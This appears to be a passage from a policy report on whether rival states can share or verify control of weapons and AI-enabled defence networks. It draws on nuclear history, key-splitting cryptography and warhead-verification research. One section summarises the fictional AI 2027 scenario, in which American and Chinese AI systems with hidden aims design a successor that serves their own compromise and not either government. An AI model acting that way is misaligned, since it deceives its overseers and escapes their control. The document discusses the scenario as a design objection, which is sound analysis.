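The United States had tried to improve Soviet control long before the coup by talking about its own locks. John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described them in a public speech in December 1962, partly in the hope that Moscow would do something similar. The speech did little harm to American security, because knowing the general idea of a lock doesn't help anyone open one. The Soviet Union acquired unlock codes of its own, though the speech may have played no part in that.

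Nobody in Washington could check the arrangement in August 1991. On 2 September the American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev whether he had kept control of the nuclear weapons during the coup. Gorbachev answered "Absolutely", according to a Soviet record published by the National Security Archive (2021). His terminal had been disconnected or erased for most of that time. He may have meant that the General Staff had kept control, but Nunn had asked whether he himself had. Gorbachev was the victim of the capture and wanted American help, yet he still gave a rival a more reassuring answer than the facts supported. Any government in his position would be tempted to do the same, because admitting to a loss of control invites contempt abroad and another attempt at home.

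Nunn was not reassured, and he helped create the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, usually called Nunn-Lugar after him and Senator Richard Lugar. President George H.W. Bush signed it into law about three months later. The programme helped remove nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, and helped Russia meet its obligations under the START I arms treaty. Bush also announced large unilateral nuclear cuts on 27 September, and Gorbachev replied with his own on 5 October. The National Security Archive judges that without this exchange, hundreds or thousands of warheads would have remained in more than a dozen republics when the Soviet Union broke up.

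These measures are the best evidence that a rival can help a state with a domestic danger. They worked by leaving fewer weapons in fewer places for anyone to capture, but they didn't settle who in Moscow could give an order. They also needed a host that was short of money and willing to accept help, and a healthy state with a modern air-defence network might be neither.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the administration of George W. Bush debated whether to share its nuclear weapon locks with Pakistan, an American ally. It decided that the law didn't allow it, although Washington had earlier helped France and Russia with sensitive points of nuclear security, according to an article by the reporters David Sanger and William Broad quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007). Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, summarised another part of the article, which said Pakistanis suspected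 that American technology in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington turn the weapons off.

The story of the kill switch rests on newspaper reporting, and Dawn's summary doesn't identify the officials who feared it. *Nuclear Security in Pakistan* (Khan 2009) offers scholarly support for the wider point that Western alarm about the arsenal created fear and mistrust between the two allies. The suspicion is also reasonable, because a lock is meant to make a weapon fail when the wrong person tries to use it, and the supplier could have given itself a say in who counted as the wrong person.

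Pakistan's fear of the United States may have made its nuclear weapons easier to steal. After American troops killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011, the head of the agency that guards the arsenal reportedly received orders to hide the weapons from the United States. Deccan Herald's *Pakistan's nuclear weapons vulnerable to theft*, relaying an American magazine report with unnamed sources, reports that the agency scattered components among more sites and avoided using well-defended convoys. If that is true, Pakistan accepted a greater risk of theft at home to reduce the risk from a foreign government.

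### A monitor who watches the keys

B could still help A without supplying any part of the weapon. Suppose A's network enters automatic mode only when two of ten named office-holders sign the order with their digital keys. A keeps the list of valid keys in a register and sends the register's fingerprint to a small team of B's monitors who live near the command centre. A also promises 48 hours' notice of any change. A faction that lacked two willing key-holders would have to add a key of its own. The monitors would see the fingerprint change within minutes, and expelling them would also be a warning.

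If the faction had to change the keys before it could fire, B would be warned before the first shot. B could move its aircraft away from the border and refuse to recognise the new leaders, or tell the world that they had altered the command of the network. In 1991 Soviet commanders held back partly because the plotters looked likely to fail, and an announcement like this might make others hold back too. Certain exposure would make a coup riskier for the plotters, even if it prevented few coups.

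A and B could also ease the military competition that Davidson and colleagues expect will weaken safeguards. If A could see that B still required two people to approve automatic mode, A's generals would have a weaker case for dropping their own two-person rule. This benefit doesn't require B to judge anyone's loyalty.

Monitors would miss a faction that already held two keys, and they would see many innocent changes. If each of the ten office-holders serves for two years, A replaces about five keys a year, or a hundred in two decades, and there may be one attempted coup or none in that time. Notice would explain most of the changes. But a minister's sudden death and a minister's arrest by plotters would both lead to an urgent replacement, and the new government would describe both as routine. Even Boldyrev, who had far better access than any foreign team would, first heard that a rock slide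 had cut his cable.

### What B would do with the news

Even when the monitors are sure, B has to decide whether to say so. It might keep quiet to protect another source inside A's government, or because nobody has yet fired at B. It might also be unable to reach anyone it can trust. During the August 1991 coup, a call from Washington to Gorbachev would have had to go through telephone exchanges that the KGB had cut off, and a call to the General Staff would have reached officers whose loyalties Washington could not be sure of.

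B might also welcome the disorder. On 5 September 1991, two weeks after the coup collapsed, Bush's advisers discussed the Soviet Union's future. The administration was trying to help Gorbachev, but Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, argued that the union's voluntary break-up was in America's interest. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw an advantage in dividing command of the strategic weapons among several republics, because it might reduce the size of an attack on the United States. He later called this "a benefit well worth the deterioration of unified control over the weapons" (quoted by the National Security Archive). Bush and his secretary of state, James Baker, preferred to keep the union together.

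A government that expects to deal with the usurper has another reason for caution. Bush's first public comment on the coup called it "extra-constitutional", a milder word than unconstitutional, and Scowcroft later explained that the administration hadn't wanted to burn its bridges with people who might win. If A's lawful president were hostile to B and the plotting general wanted a settlement, B's government might keep its monitors' reports to itself.

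B could also falsely announce that somebody had changed A's command keys, which could set A's generals against one another or provoke a purge during a crisis. A would need a way to disprove the claim, for instance by letting a third state receive the same fingerprints.

A's officials have good reasons to treat all this as interference. Monitors who report on a change of command keys are reporting on who holds power in A, and a president may replace a general for reasons he doesn't want to explain to B. Officials would also cite Iraq, where inspectors reportedly helped coup plotters. A president who planned to override his own constitution would object most strongly, but he could use the same arguments as an honest one, so B would learn little from his refusal.

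A might accept monitors more readily if they could only watch and report. Requiring a key held by B to put A's network into automatic mode would do more to stop a usurper, but it would also give B a say in whether A can defend itself.

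## The case for rivals controlling a system jointly

Some proposals would deliberately give B a say in whether A's interceptors fire, and give A the same say over B's. If interceptors fire only when both governments approve, a general who seizes A's command posts can't fire them without B's approval. B wouldn't need to understand the model inside computer 217, only the lock that requires both approvals. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) discuss a similar idea for AI development in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, in which the major powers hold keys and a large training run can't start without their consent. They think such methods are very promising if the cryptography proves feasible.

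### How to split a key

Cutting a launch code in half is a poor way to share it, because each half makes the rest easier to guess. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979. Suppose the code is 7. Draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and give each holder one point on it. A gets (1, 10), B gets (2, 13) and a neutral state gets (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the code. One point alone tells its holder nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. (Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that keeps only remainders.)

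A curve determined by three points would require three holders to agree. In general, the designer can choose how many holders there are, n, and how many of them must agree, k.

Once the holders combine their points, though, the owner of the computer that combined them has the whole code and can use it again alone. With threshold signatures, a newer technique, each holder uses its share to sign a particular order, and the launcher checks the combined signature. The complete key never exists in one place, so A and B must both approve each use.

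### What a second key gains and costs

Suppose each side has a 5 per cent chance in any year of misusing its key, and a 5 per cent chance of failing to turn it when needed. A network with a single key has the same chances of misuse and failure. If the network needs two keys, it is misused only if both sides misuse theirs, and the chance of that falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. But the chance that both sides turn their keys when needed is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 per cent, so the chance that the network fails when needed rises to 9.75 per cent.

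| Keys needed | Chance of misuse | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 5% | 5% |
| Either of two | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14.26% |

Requiring a second key makes misuse 20 times rarer but failure almost twice as likely. Nuclear forces face the same trade-off, known as the always/never problem. Giving a third state a key and requiring any two of the three makes both misuse and failure less likely than with a single key. However, B and the third state could then fire A's interceptors without A's key.

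All these figures assume that the holders act independently. The second key prevents nothing if the two governments collude, or if both sides save time by letting computers turn their keys and both computers run the same flawed program. With the same program, whatever makes one computer approve a wrong shot makes the other approve it too, so the chance of misuse goes back to 5 per cent. Even if only one of each side's five percentage points comes from a flaw in code they share, the chance of joint misuse is about 1.2 per cent, nearly five times the figure in the table.

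How likely B is to fail to act also depends on who is attacking. B will turn its key if a third country fires a missile at both states, but is very unlikely to do so if the aircraft approaching A are B's own. If B would refuse 95 per cent of the time in that case, A's network would fail about as often. So A could accept joint control of a defence against third countries, but not of the network that protects it from B.

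### Thor and the Multilateral Force

Britain and the United States jointly controlled nuclear missiles through a two-key system for about four years. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how an agreement of 22 February 1958 brought 60 American Thor missiles to Britain, each with a range of 1,500 miles. Royal Air Force crews operated the missiles, while American officers kept control of the warheads. Orders came down two separate chains of command. The British key started the launch sequence, and the American key armed the warhead.

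The original plan was to store the warheads away from the missiles, which would have taken 24 to 57 hours to get ready. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. In May 1960 it was decided to keep the warheads fitted so that the missiles could be ready in 15 minutes. Christian Herter, the American secretary of state, had been warned that this would leave one of the firing keys as the only real American control.

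That control had gaps. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway. Engineers fixed the fault in all the missiles, but Britain later learned that a particular combination of accidents could have launched many of them at the same time. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways round the two keys was "a game we all played", apparently to improve the system.

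Twigge and Scott think British crews could perhaps have armed the missiles by themselves in a crisis, since the Thors never had permissive action links. They find it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British, because only one American took part in each launch. Each government had one key, but the British also had the missiles and most of the people around them. If B's key controlled launchers on A's territory, A's engineers would have the same advantage and years to use it.

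Joint control also depends on communication. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Sir Kenneth Cross, who commanded Britain's bombers and the Thors, tried repeatedly to reach the Air Ministry in London and the American Strategic Air Command. By his account, nobody answered, but his senior staff officer remembered continuous contact with both. The last Thors went off duty in August 1963, after the British government decided that they cost too much and could not survive a first strike well enough to retaliate.

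NATO also considered a force that no single member could easily seize. From 1960 American officials promoted the Multilateral Force, which in its best-known form would have been 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles. Each ship's crew would have come from several countries, and the United States would have kept a veto over firing. A mixed crew served on an American destroyer in 1964 and 1965. But France opposed the plan, Britain was reluctant, and the Soviet Union objected to any West German share in nuclear weapons. President Lyndon Johnson stopped pressing for the plan in December 1964, and it lapsed.

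In both schemes, the allies sharing the weapons expected to fight the same enemy. Washington and London already coordinated their nuclear strike plans, so each had reason to think the other would turn its key in the war they were preparing for. Even so, the allies gave up the more ambitious scheme, and rivals would have to agree on much more.

### Reagan's offer and Gorbachev's answer

Ronald Reagan came closest to offering a rival joint control of a weapons system. His Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, was a research programme on stopping nuclear missiles in flight. At a summit in Reykjavik on 11 October 1986, he told Mikhail Gorbachev that the United States would share the benefits if the defence proved feasible. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gorbachev said he couldn't take the offer seriously. He said the United States wouldn't give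 the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories, and that sharing high technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan replied that he would abandon the project if he thought others wouldn't get the benefits, but Gorbachev doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

Reagan tried again the next morning. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session, he proposed a binding treaty on sharing the research and argued that a technology available to everyone would threaten nobody. When his secretary of state, George Shultz, mentioned a cooperative transition to missile defences, Gorbachev interrupted to say that the Soviet Union did not recognise the concept.

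Reagan offered to help the Soviet Union build its own defence, but he did not offer it a key to the American one. Had Gorbachev accepted, each country would have had a separate system that its own controllers could seize. But his objection also applies to joint control. A promise to share later depends on every future American president, and Gorbachev had seen what Washington was refusing to sell him at the time. B needs to trust its rival less if it already holds a key and helped to build the lock.

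### Sharing warnings instead of weapons

Rivals have found it easier to agree to share information about missile launches than to agree to joint control. A government that receives its rival's radar data can still decide for itself what to do, which it could not if it needed its rival's key to act.

In September 1998 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to exchange early-warning data, partly because Washington feared that Russia's decaying warning system could cause a mistaken launch. Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed the detailed agreement in Moscow on 4 June 2000. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) mentions the need to limit the consequences of a false warning of attack. The two countries would set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. The White House's *Agreement on the Establishment of a Joint Warning Center* (2000) called it their first permanent joint operation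 involving both countries' military personnel. They had already run a temporary joint project on the Year 2000 computer problem, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000).

Ten years later the centre still did not exist. Collina (2010), in *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification*, attributes the delay first to disputes over tax and liability, and then to Russian concern about American missile defence plans.

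A centre like this could help A and B guard against some kinds of capture. If altered software in A's network labelled an airliner as a bomber, B's radar data could give A's operators a reason to wait. But B could also send false data to make them wait during a real attack, so A would have to decide in advance how long to hold fire when B's data contradicted its own. The centre would not stop a general who knew that the target was an airliner and wanted to hit it.

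At a NATO summit in Lisbon in November 2010, Russian President Dmitry Medvedev proposed a common missile defence for Europe with shared command and control, in which each side would be responsible for its own sector. In 2012 NATO instead offered two joint centres, one to combine data and one to plan operations, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021).

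American officials had already ruled out anything closer. Collina's sources told him in 2010 that a dual key for interceptors did not appear to be under consideration. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American arms control negotiator, said President Obama had decided that "NATO will protect NATO". James Woolsey, a former CIA director, still warned against giving Russia "red button" authority, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that the administration had no intention of doing so.

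NATO and Russian military staffs held four joint exercises between 2004 and 2008 and more in 2012, so they had some practice working together. But their governments disagreed about who should control a joint missile defence system. Putin dissolved his government's working group on missile defence cooperation with NATO in October 2013, and the United States suspended military contacts the following March, after Russia took Crimea.

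### One international project instead of several national ones

Governments might find it easier to share control of something new than of a weapon they already own. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine the most ambitious version of this idea, an international monopoly on the most powerful AI. Like Coe and Vaynman, they think a great power may refuse inspections thorough enough to catch cheating. In their list of arms control treaties since 1868, major powers never accepted verified limits on a powerful military technology that had no substitute.

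Under a monopoly, one international body would control something every developer needs, perhaps the supply of advanced chips. Inspectors would have to make sure no state had enough chips for a rival project, but they wouldn't need to know what each state's computers were doing.

The idea of joint control comes from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, in which an American committee concluded unanimously that a system relying on inspection offered no prospect of security from nuclear weapons. The committee proposed an international authority that would control uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. To guard against capture, the authority would spread its plants among several countries, so a state that seized the plants on its own soil would alert the others, which would still have plants on theirs. The Soviet Union rejected the version that the United States took to the United Nations,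 and the plan failed.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest a blunter safeguard for an AI monopoly, which is to build its facilities where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons. They also expect the United States and China to be more willing to give each other a key to a third party's facilities than to their own networks. If this is right, A and B should start by jointly controlling something neither yet depends on, such as the neutral data centre where they would test each other's models.

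They don't conclude that a monopoly is best. A small club of powers that keeps the technology from everyone else, as under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, seems more feasible to them, though they think it is too soon to be sure. One argument for the monopoly is that a scientific body might lack the physical means to dominate anyone. This would not apply to an international body that ran an air-defence network, because it would have interceptors as well as software.

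A government could also centralise AI development on its own. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes safeguards for an American project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. She takes no position on whether the United States should have such a project. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or forbid important steps, such as training a new model or letting an existing one do more. At fixed checkpoints, work would stop until staff had made a case that continuing was safe. Technicians as well as leaders could order an emergency pause.

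Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes that an employee who disagrees with a decision could stay anonymous while a representative argues the case. Urgent warnings would travel by a system modelled on CRITIC, an American intelligence channel created in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The proposal also includes prepared responses to the theft of a model and to an attempt by insiders to seize power.

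These rules would help Americans restrain one another but would give China little reassurance, since in her account a likely purpose of the project is to reach AGI before autocratic rivals do. A jointly owned project could adapt the emergency pause so that either government could stop work alone, but both would have to agree before it continued. A needless stop to a training run would waste money and time, but in an air-defence network the same rule would let B switch off A's defences an hour before attacking.

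### A system that both sides trust

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, illustrates the main objection to joint control. In one of its endings, American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace treaty and design a common successor to enforce it. Each government accepts the successor because its own AI helped design it. But both AIs have hidden aims, and the successor serves a compromise between those aims instead of serving either government.

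The scenario shows a weakness in how two rivals would judge a shared system. Each state's experts would look for signs that the system favoured the other state, so a system loyal to neither could satisfy both groups. The scenario is not evidence that this will happen.

Supporters of joint control can answer that A and B don't need to share or trust a model. Each could build a simple switch, and they could wire the two in series in the firing circuit, so that current reaches the launcher only when both are closed. Each state would then have to trust only its own switch to prevent a launch it opposed. A model could recommend a shot but couldn't close either switch. People from both states would have to guard the launcher, much as mixed crews would have sailed the Multilateral Force, to stop the host from rewiring the circuit. The arrangement would fail in automatic mode, because software would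 then have to close the switches.

### Two keys and a third country

Two keys protect A and B from each other, but they don't protect anyone else. Suppose country C lies between them, within range of a network they control jointly. If A and B agree to shoot down C's aircraft, both turn their keys and the lock works as designed. The 0.25 per cent in the table doesn't apply here, because the two governments are acting together.

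Emery-Xu and colleagues raise the same danger for an international monopoly. They expect poorer countries to be wary of one because a group of states could take political control of it and exclude everyone else from its benefits. Rivalry between the leading powers does not reliably prevent this, since even bitter rivals can cooperate when both gain from restricting others. As Emery-Xu and colleagues note, the United States and the Soviet Union colluded during the Cold War to uphold the non-proliferation treaty, which kept nuclear weapons from other countries. Many of those countries also wanted the treaty, however.

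The two leaders could make a similar bargain about their own populations. If A's president wanted to use the network against a rebellious province, B's president might lend his key in return for the same favour later. The second key, which was meant to stop a usurper in A, would then help him use the network.

C could ask for a third key. If any two keys were enough, A and B could still act without its consent. Each state is protected from the other two only if all three keys are required, and in the table that rule fails 14 per cent of the time. A and B would also have to agree to give C the key, and they would have least reason to agree if they planned to use the network against it.

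## Can both sides trust the same inspection equipment?

A lock that needs two or three keys gives no protection if one state has secretly altered it. The neutral data centre, the recorders on A's consoles and the gateway that fingerprints a data centre's traffic have the same weakness, because each contains equipment that both A and B have to trust. Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem since the late 1980s. They wanted a machine that could check whether a warhead was genuine without revealing its design.

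In the early 2000s, American officials showed visiting Russian inspectors a machine for checking weapon components. The Russians could not examine the components and saw only a green light meant to confirm that they were real. One inspector said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery, as the Princeton professor Alexander Glaser recalls in Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*.

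### Who looks last

Suppose A and B agree on a reader, a small box that an inspector connects to computer 217. It calculates the software's fingerprint, compares it with the approved one and shows a green or red light. The reader is an information barrier because it handles secret information but displays only an agreed result.

A must be sure that the reader leaks nothing, for example through a hidden transmitter or a memory that keeps a copy of the radar program. B must be sure that a green light means approved software, and that A has not hidden a switch in the reader that turns the light green for any computer. Arms-control engineers call A's check certification and B's check authentication.

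Either job is fairly easy by itself, according to *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos. But each job can undo the other. If B inspects the reader in private, A can't be sure that B hasn't added a transmitter. If A then takes it back to check it, B can't be sure of the green light. Both sides will therefore insist on the last private inspection, which only one can have.

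The host seems to have the stronger position, because it demands complete certainty that no secret will escape, while the inspector accepts "appropriate" confidence. MacArthur and colleagues think two things offset this advantage. Either side can reject the equipment, and under most treaties each state takes turns as host and inspector. If a state hides a switch in the reader its rival uses, it has to expect the rival to do the same.

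Engineers on both sides want much the same design, with few parts, simple circuits, complete documentation and no "black boxes" (components that only one side understands). The host cares more that the device holds no secrets once it is off, while the inspector cares more about seals that show tampering, because the equipment is in the host's building.

### Ten copies and a random choice

The Los Alamos procedure gets round the dispute over the last look by using several identical devices. For ten readers, it would work like this:

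| Step | What happens to the readers | Whom it reassures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Joint design | Engineers from both states design the reader together, and each state keeps an identical reference copy | Both |
| 2. Certification | A examines all ten finished readers in private | A |
| 3. Random choice | B picks one for the inspection and at least one to take home. The two states seal the spares together | B |
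| 4. Dismantling | B's laboratory takes its copy apart and compares it with the design | B |
| 5. Joint testing | Both states try out the reader chosen for the inspection | B |
| 6. Use | B's inspectors connect that reader to computer 217 | Both, if the earlier steps worked |

A is the last to inspect the reader that B will use, and does so in private. B never opens that reader, but it can do whatever it likes to another copy, and A can't know in advance which copy B will choose.

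The more readers B takes home, the more this reassures it. Suppose A has hidden a switch in five of the ten readers, the number that gives it the best chance of success. A succeeds only if B picks an altered reader for the inspection and a clean one for its laboratory, which happens about 28 per cent of the time. If B takes home three readers instead of one, A's best chance falls to about 13 per cent. To get that chance, A would have to alter two readers, and B would catch A more than half the time. These figures assume that B's laboratory detects any alteration in the readers it examines.

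The procedure also depends on unbroken custody. A has to guard the chosen reader from the moment A certifies it, and B has to watch the same reader inside A's building from the moment B chooses it.

Joint testing provides less assurance than it seems to. A good test uses a sample whose contents the machine's builder doesn't know. For warhead equipment, the samples would be kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium in the host's own facility, and MacArthur and colleagues found it hard to imagine how anyone could put one into the machine without the host knowing which it was. A and B could run such a test more easily. B could prepare a hundred memory cards with dummy programs, alter one instruction on some of them, and feed them to the reader in an order that A didn't know. However, the test could miss a hidden switch that stayed inactive until the reader was given A's real software.

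MacArthur and colleagues warned that random selection could become cumbersome and expensive, and that people often invoked it without understanding how it would work in practice. They also assumed that both parties wanted the treaty to succeed, which may not be true in a capture. A's government may want B to have a reader that reports accurately, while the technicians who certify it belong to the faction that plans to misuse the network.

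### Neutrons, plutonium and templates

Inspectors had the most success when the question was easy. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty), they used neutron measurements to tell the SS-20, which carried three warheads, from the SS-25, which carried one. The host agreed to let inspectors see the readings, so nobody had to trust a device that showed only a pass or fail result. Even so, Harack and colleagues note that work on the treaty's verification hardware began years before the signing.

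The measurements inspectors need to confirm that an object is a real warhead also reveal much more about it. Inspectors can use an information barrier, which hides this extra detail, in two ways. They can check for agreed attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, or compare the object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency ran the Trilateral Initiative, which dealt with material from dismantled weapons. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, lists three attributes they chose to check. The object had to contain plutonium, the plutonium had to have at most one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, and the plutonium's mass had to exceed an agreed minimum. Experts demonstrated a prototype that showed only whether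 an object passed.

The experts concluded that no technical problem prevented the agency from doing the work, but they had not settled how its inspectors could know that nobody had tampered with the equipment. If the agency built the equipment, the states might need 18 months to review it. The experts thought it more workable for the states to build several copies. The agency would then take a sample to examine and seal the rest, much as Los Alamos later proposed. The initiative ended mainly for political reasons. The Americans wanted to submit whole weapon cores, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first, and new governments in both countries had other priorities.

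An inspector would have had a lot of hardware and software to check. The American prototype for the initiative used four computers to collect data and a fifth to combine them, according to *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019). One of its successors ran on Windows XP.

Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, developed the best-known template system, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS). It reduces the gamma rays from a warhead to 16 numbers and compares them with the template. Staff at Pantex, an American nuclear weapons plant, had used an earlier version since 1994 to identify plutonium cores in their containers. The method therefore works for an owner who trusts the machine. A foreign inspector can't see any part of the template, because TRIS stores it electronically and signs it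 as a single block.

Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, found that no inspector had ever authenticated an information barrier. They knew of one American barrier that officials had certified for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors, but the visitors could not check it.

### Torland and Luvania

Britain and Norway began studying the problem together in 2007, the first time a state with nuclear weapons and one without had done so. In exercises in 2008 and 2009, Norwegians playing the fictional state of Torland dismantled a mock bomb called Odin while Britons playing inspectors from the fictional state of Luvania watched.

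The inspectors asked to measure the bomb outside its container, arguing that they could then be sure what they were measuring. The hosts suspected a ploy and refused. Cliff and colleagues report that the inspectors later admitted they had partly wanted more time to look at the bomb's shape.

In December 2010 the teams swapped roles at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), Norway and the United Kingdom report that the hosts gave the Norwegian inspectors no plans of the building and described it so ambiguously that the inspectors misunderstood its function. They couldn't work out how somebody might remove material unseen. The hosts also refused to discuss how the weapon container was made, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether their seals would work or whether the hosts could fool the radiation detector. The inspectors left without a suitable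 inspection plan.

*Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes another exercise, in 2010 and 2011, in which American and British teams quarrelled over authentication itself. The inspectors did not expect to have to justify their checks on the equipment. The hosts expected an equal say, because a badly handled check could make an honest state appear to have broken the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, which quotes the review, reports that the inspectors found the hosts' questions intrusive and rebuffed them, which made the hosts doubt the inspectors' sincerity. These teams came from close allies and represented fictional states, whereas A and B would be rivals arguing over a real air-defence network.

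The British and Norwegian engineers made more progress with their equipment. Their first prototype could detect only cobalt-60, which stood in for bomb material, but in 2012 they measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. They wrote the software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in instructions close to the processor's own, to see which version an inspector could check more easily. But Norway and the United Kingdom stressed in 2015 that the device was a research tool and would be hard to use in a real inspection. In the early exercises, the players had only pretended to authenticate the inspectors' equipment because doing so for real was too difficult.

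### A processor from the arcade

Kütt and Glaser concluded that almost thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted information barrier by 2019. They blamed a lack of trust in the electronics. Their solution was a processor so old and simple that both sides could understand all of it.

They chose the 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early home computers and arcade games. It has 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors, so both sides know what a genuine one should contain. It is also implausible that its designers hid a flaw to defeat an inspection machine nobody had yet imagined.

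Kütt and Glaser connected an Apple IIe computer containing this chip to an ordinary radiation detector. Their program counts 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. For each group, it subtracts the template's count from the new count, squares the difference and divides by the template's count. If the template has 10,000 gamma rays in a group and the new object has 10,300, that group scores 300² ÷ 10,000, or 9. The program adds the 12 scores, and the object fails if the total is above an agreed limit.

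The prototype measured a cobalt source 150 times, then another 150 times with a weak caesium source added. The two sets of totals were clearly separate. Glaser and colleagues later applied the method to measurements of a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball and put the template on a punched card. The host keeps the card secret and gives the inspector only its fingerprint. To reveal part of the template later, the host can cover the card with a mask that leaves only the agreed holes visible.

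These experiments show that a 1970s chip is powerful enough for the job, but not that rival states would accept it. Kütt and Glaser still planned to look for ways to confirm that a particular 6502 is genuine, perhaps with X-ray microscopy. An inspector would also have to check the computer's other components.

*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) proposes a newer design from Sandia, in which the host supplies the hardware that processes secret data and the inspector supplies the program that runs on it. Each side also supplies its own unit to receive the result. The host then can't simply write a program that always shows green, and the inspector can't build a transmitter into the hardware. The host would still need to check that the program can't leak a secret through the result.

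Five years after Kütt and Glaser's conclusion, Brotz and colleagues still called trust in the measuring system a major challenge. By 2026 some AI researchers had given up on a processor both sides could trust and proposed splitting the light in a data centre's fibre-optic cables instead.

### Proving a match without revealing the measurement

Another approach keeps the secret out of the measurement, so the equipment cannot leak it. Glaser, Barak and the physicist Robert Goldston proposed it in 2014. It is based on the zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing anything else.

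The two sides send neutrons through a warhead onto a grid of detectors. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one of the detectors, and this number is secret. Before the measurement, the host privately loads that detector with 700 counts, so a genuine warhead brings it to 1,000. The host loads each of the other detectors with whatever number it needs, so the inspector sees about 1,000 everywhere if the warhead is genuine. A fake that lets 350 neutrons through would bring the first detector to 1,050.

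The host could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. It therefore has to prepare two sets of detectors, one for a warhead both sides accept as genuine and one for the warhead under inspection. The inspector decides at random which set to use with each warhead. A set made for a fake has an even chance of being placed behind the genuine warhead, where its readings would be wrong. A cheating host would get through five rounds undetected about 3 per cent of the time. The detectors can be vials of gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so neither side has to trust any electronics.

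The method still needs one warhead that both sides know to be genuine, perhaps one that the inspector picks from a missile. It shows only that two objects affect neutrons in the same way. That is enough to detect a warhead without its plutonium, but it would not help much with computer 217, because altering a few transistors would hardly change how the computer affects neutrons.

### One computer out of 400

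B could ask to dismantle some of A's computers, say 40 of the 400, which B would choose at random. If somebody has altered eight, the chance of missing all of them is 360/400 × 359/399 × ... × 353/393, or about 43 per cent, so B has about a 57 per cent chance of finding at least one. If somebody has altered only one, the chance of finding it is 10 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, B would again need 380 computers, and dismantling them would leave A with 20.

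A treaty that limits the number of weapons can tolerate such odds, because a state that hides one warhead among thousands gains very little. The Trilateral experts planned their sampling on the assumption that a change of about one per cent in the monitored stock might matter strategically. The parties never formally adopted this threshold, which would be four of A's computers.

Capture is different because a single altered computer may be enough for a faction to start a war. An intruder might also use that computer to reach others. Harack and colleagues describe this danger for groups of AI chips, where one modified part could give an outsider access to large amounts of secret data. They conclude that inspecting finished hardware can't guard against it.

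Repeating the inspection helps only against alterations that last. If B dismantled 40 computers every year and A replaced them with clean ones, five years of inspections would have a 41 per cent chance of finding a single altered computer. But a faction could avoid most of these inspections by installing its computer the week before it acts.

### Tens of billions of transistors

B's laboratory might also fail to recognise an altered computer. An engineer who checked one transistor per second would finish a 6502 in about 70 minutes, but would need more than 1,200 years for a chip with 40 billion transistors. Automated microscopes work much faster, but an advanced AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. According to Harack and colleagues, a laboratory could in theory photograph each layer and then remove it to reach the next, destroying the chip in the process. The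 laboratory would learn what that chip had contained, but not what the next computer's chip contains, because there is no known way to prove that two such chips are identical.

This also weakens the Los Alamos procedure. If the reader contained an advanced processor, B could take home nine of the ten copies and still not be sure about the tenth. The two states could instead watch the chips being made. But leading companies such as the manufacturer TSMC and the designer Nvidia depend on trade secrets, and their governments would probably object.

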